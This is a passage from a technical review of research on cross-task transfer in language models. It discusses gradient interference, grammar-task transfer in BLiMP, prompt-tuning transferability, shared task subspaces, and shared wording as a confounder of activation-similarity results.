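Now take a single weight matrix in the model, with one input from each task. Let *x* be the activation that enters the matrix, and let *e* be the rate at which the loss changes with each number that comes out. The part of the calculation that concerns this matrix is

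*g*_A · *g*_B = (*x*_A · *x*_B) × (*e*_A · *e*_B)

The first factor depends on how similar the activations are, and the second on whether the two tasks require similar changes to the matrix's output. Activations tend to have positive similarity even for unrelated inputs, so the second factor usually determines whether the effect is good or bad, and the first determines how strong it is.

For example, suppose one task requires the answer "8" and another requires "eight", and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 in both tasks. Training on the first task raises the logit for "8" and lowers the logit for "eight". This makes the model worse at the second task if the two tasks have similar activations just before the output, but if those activations are at right angles, the change to the output matrix has no effect on the second task. Moving these two tasks into the same cluster could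 increase interference between them.

Real training involves many matrices, inputs and steps, so the formula is only a guide. But it shows why we should not expect closeness to help in general. Tasks that lie close together affect each other more, which helps only if they need compatible changes.

Li and colleagues found results consistent with this. They studied 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment classification and translation, and used edge attribution patching to find the components that mattered for each task. Fine-tuning on one task generally made the model worse at the other. The decline tended to be larger when the tasks shared more of their important components.

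They then froze the shared components, fine-tuned only the remaining weights on the first task, and found that performance on the second task partly recovered. This is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the suspected cause. However, freezing any part of a model limits how much it can change, so the most informative comparison would be to freeze the same number of components that the tasks do not share. The experiment also did not include arithmetic, and it concerns shared components, which tasks can have even if their activations lie far apart.

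### Learning one point of grammar

An earlier study, *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces* (Weber, Bruni and colleagues, 2024), measured transfer between much more similar tasks. Its method, similarity probing, is to test a model on many tasks, train a separate copy on each one, and then retest every copy on all the tasks. The changes in score show how learning each task affects performance on the others.

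Their tasks came from BLiMP, a set of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "John did not see anything" and "John did see anything". BLiMP has 67 kinds of pair, grouped into 13 broader grammatical phenomena.

Almost every English sentence gives a model practice in grammar and vocabulary beyond the task being trained, so ordinary fine-tuning would have isolated these tasks poorly. Weber and colleagues instead calculated a gradient for the grammatical sentences and subtracted the gradient for the ungrammatical ones, which largely cancelled out whatever the sentences had in common. They updated only the weights where the difference was large enough, about 5% on average. This improved performance on the chosen task at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, and it did much less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

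They trained three models on Wikipedia, with 27, 70 and 203 million parameters. For the largest, they compared the measured transfer between tasks with several possible predictors:

| Predictor | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|
| Whether the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions | 0.69 |
| Whether the tasks update the same weights | 0.39 |
| Whether they belong to the same grammatical phenomenon | 0.33 |
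| How much vocabulary they share | 0.16 |

We would expect the first correlation from the formula above, since gradient direction determines the effect of a small training step. The correlation does little to explain why two tasks' gradients agree. The lower figure for shared weights also makes sense, because two tasks can use the same weights but need them to change in opposite directions.

In the last two rows, belonging to the same phenomenon predicted transfer better than shared vocabulary did, so wording does not seem to account for all of the transfer. Weber and colleagues also found that larger models generalised better across related tasks, and that related tasks shared more weights as training went on. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and all the tasks involve judging English sentences.

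### Reusing trained prompts

Researchers can also measure transfer with prompt tuning. They train a prompt on one task, place it in front of inputs from another, and see how well the model performs without further training.

In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested how well prompts trained on one task worked on others, using 17 language tasks of six types, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarisation. Prompts generally worked well on other tasks of the same type, and sometimes better than the prompt trained on the target task. On tasks of a different type, they were often no better than random vectors. Exceptions included prompts for question answering and summarisation, which worked to some extent on sentiment analysis.

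Su and colleagues then tested what could predict these results. One candidate was the position of the prompt vectors. Another was the set of feed-forward neurons that each prompt activated. To measure the second, they gave the model a prompt without any task input and recorded which neurons in the top three layers were active at the position that produces the answer. For two prompts,

overlap = number of neurons active for both ÷ √(number active for the first × number active for the second)

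If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and have 60 in common, their overlap is 0.6. The table shows the rank correlation between three of the measures and the prompts' performance on each target task.

| Measure of similarity between prompts | RoBERTa-large (330 million parameters) | T5-XXL (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, comparing whole prompts | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Cosine similarity, averaged over pairs of vectors | 0.45 | 0.34 |
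| Overlap of active neurons | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The overlap of active neurons was the best predictor in both models, but only slightly better than cosine similarity. It was also less accurate in larger versions of T5. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can produce similar behaviour by activating different ones. When they counted only the neurons activated by each of three separately trained prompts for the same task, the correlation for T5-XXL rose from 0.37 to 0.46.

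*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) also found that comparing only neurons with task-specific skills raised the average correlation with transfer from 0.53 to 0.71. A measure limited to the task-relevant parts of a model can therefore predict transfer better than one that counts everything, which is a reason to doubt that distance between whole activations is the best predictor.

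None of the 17 tasks was arithmetic, and even within language, shared answer words may explain part of the result. Sentiment tasks probably have many of these in common, such as "positive" and "negative". A prompt that makes these words likely will help on several of the tasks and will probably activate similar neurons where the answer appears.

### One subspace for many tasks

Successful prompts for different tasks might also have something in common that the distances between them do not reveal. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether prompts for many tasks lie in one small subspace, meaning a set of prompts each of which a few numbers can describe (*Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*).

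They used BART-base, a model with 139 million parameters, and trained a prompt of 76,800 numbers for each of 100 tasks. They then trained one network to compress each prompt to 250 numbers and another to turn those numbers back into a working prompt. For a new task, they kept the second network fixed and adjusted only the 250 numbers. This achieved 83% of the performance of full prompt tuning on 20 tasks not used to train the two networks, and 97% on new data for the original 100 tasks.

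The figure for new tasks is hard to interpret without the model's score with no task training. The average score on these tasks was 40.1 with full prompt tuning and 33.7 with 250 numbers, but still 28.0 with only five. Either very few numbers are enough to describe a useful prompt, or many of the tasks are easy to do moderately well.

The type of task made a large difference. Qin and colleagues built one subspace from 35 classification tasks, where the answer is a label, and another from 35 non-classification tasks, such as summarisation and question answering. The table compares average scores on new tasks using 250 numbers with those from full prompt tuning.

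| Tasks used to build the subspace | New tasks of the same kind | New tasks of the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 35.0 (full tuning: 50.9) | 7.4 (full tuning: 25.7) |
| Other | 24.2 (full tuning: 28.0) | 15.8 (full tuning: 49.0) |

In a PCA plot of the numbers learned for each task, classification tasks formed a cluster separate from the other tasks. Qin and colleagues say this explains why a subspace built from one kind of task works poorly for the other.

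However, the plot came from a third subspace, built from a random mixture of both kinds of task, which worked fairly well on new tasks overall. One subspace could therefore work for both kinds even though they formed separate clusters. The poor results came from leaving one kind out when building the subspace, so the variety of tasks may matter more than whether they form a single cluster. The points in the plot also represent trained prompts, and the activations for the tasks themselves could be arranged differently.

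Tasks can lie in a common subspace without having much in common. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) describes an eight-dimensional subspace built from one fine-tuned version of a model for each task. The vectors for different tasks had low cosine similarity. Eight dimensions have room for eight task vectors at right angles to each other, so such a subspace can contain every task even if no two share a direction. Qin and colleagues measured performance on new tasks, which is better evidence that tasks have something in common.

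Qin and colleagues included two sets of mathematical word problems, MathQA and AQuA-RAT, among their 120 tasks. But they grouped the results for these with those for other multiple-choice questions, so we cannot tell whether a subspace built from language tasks would also work for the word problems.

### Comparing activation similarity with transfer

Cheng and Zhang use "transfer" to mean how often replacing activations makes the model switch tasks, and they compared this rate with activation similarity. They did no training, so the comparison shows whether tasks use interchangeable signals, not whether learning one task improves the other.

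The correlation between activation similarity and this kind of transfer was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The correlation for similarity in surface features was −0.05. Cheng and Zhang conclude that neither reliably predicts transfer. Only seven of the 56 pairings worked at least half the time, and they involved four tasks: putting a word in capitals, repeating a word, giving its length and doubling a number. Cheng and Zhang call all four procedural, although their clustering of activations had put doubling a number in a separate numeric group. Some of the successful replacements may therefore have been between tasks in different clusters. Cheng and Zhang tested each pairing only ten times, so the individual success rates are uncertain.

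Activations for different tasks can also change in the same direction while lying in different places. *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports that adding solved examples to a prompt changes activations in nearly parallel directions across tasks. The paper proposes adding the change from tasks with plenty of examples to the activations for tasks with few. If two clusters move by the same vector, the distance between them stays the same, so measuring that distance would not reveal the shared direction. However, this direction may represent something general, such as following the format of the examples, and would then not show that the tasks require similar computations.

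### Wording as a common cause

Even a strong correlation between how close two tasks' activation clusters are and how well the tasks transfer would not show that closeness causes transfer. Tasks with similar wording tend to have similar activations, and training on one also gives the model practice with words and answer formats that it needs for the other. Similar wording could therefore produce the correlation even if changing the distance between the clusters had no effect on transfer.

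Partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship remains after taking a third factor into account. With *r* for each ordinary correlation, *C* for closeness, *T* for transfer and *W* for shared wording, it is

(*r*_CT − *r*_CW × *r*_TW) ÷ √((1 − *r*_CW²) × (1 − *r*_TW²))

Suppose the correlation between closeness and transfer is 0.5, about what Su and colleagues found for neuron overlap in RoBERTa. If each also correlates at 0.7 with shared wording, the partial correlation controlling for wording is only (0.5 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02.

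The same formula supports Weber and colleagues' conclusion about grammar. In their largest model, transfer had a correlation of 0.33 with belonging to the same grammatical phenomenon but only 0.16 with shared vocabulary. For shared vocabulary to fully explain the 0.33, its correlation with belonging to the same phenomenon would have to be 0.33 ÷ 0.16, or about 2, and no correlation can exceed 1. So vocabulary, at least as they measured it, cannot be the whole explanation. But this result concerns grammatical categories, not activation clusters, and sentences can be similar in ways that a count of shared words misses.

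For arithmetic, researchers could separate the effects of calculation and format by teaching a model a new operation using only digits, then testing it on the same operation in words and on a different new operation in digits. The model should improve more on the first test if what it learns depends mainly on the calculation, and more on the second if it depends mainly on the format. Measuring activation distances before training would show which result the clusters predicted.

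Besides shared wording, a model's original training data could be a common cause. Two tasks that often appear together in that data may end up with similar activations and also help each other, without either effect causing the other. Controlling for every such factor would be difficult, so the most convincing evidence would come from changing the clusters directly.

None of these transfer studies ran the experiment Sedov and colleagues proposed, which is to move a task's cluster during training and measure the effect on other tasks. Li and colleagues came closest, but they controlled which components could change and did not constrain the activations. Wu and Varshney did change clusters in a small model by training it on task labels first, but they tested only new instructions for familiar tasks. Repeating their experiment with sums and prose would require measuring more than the distance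 between the clusters, because two clusters can move closer together while the values inside them remain incompatible.
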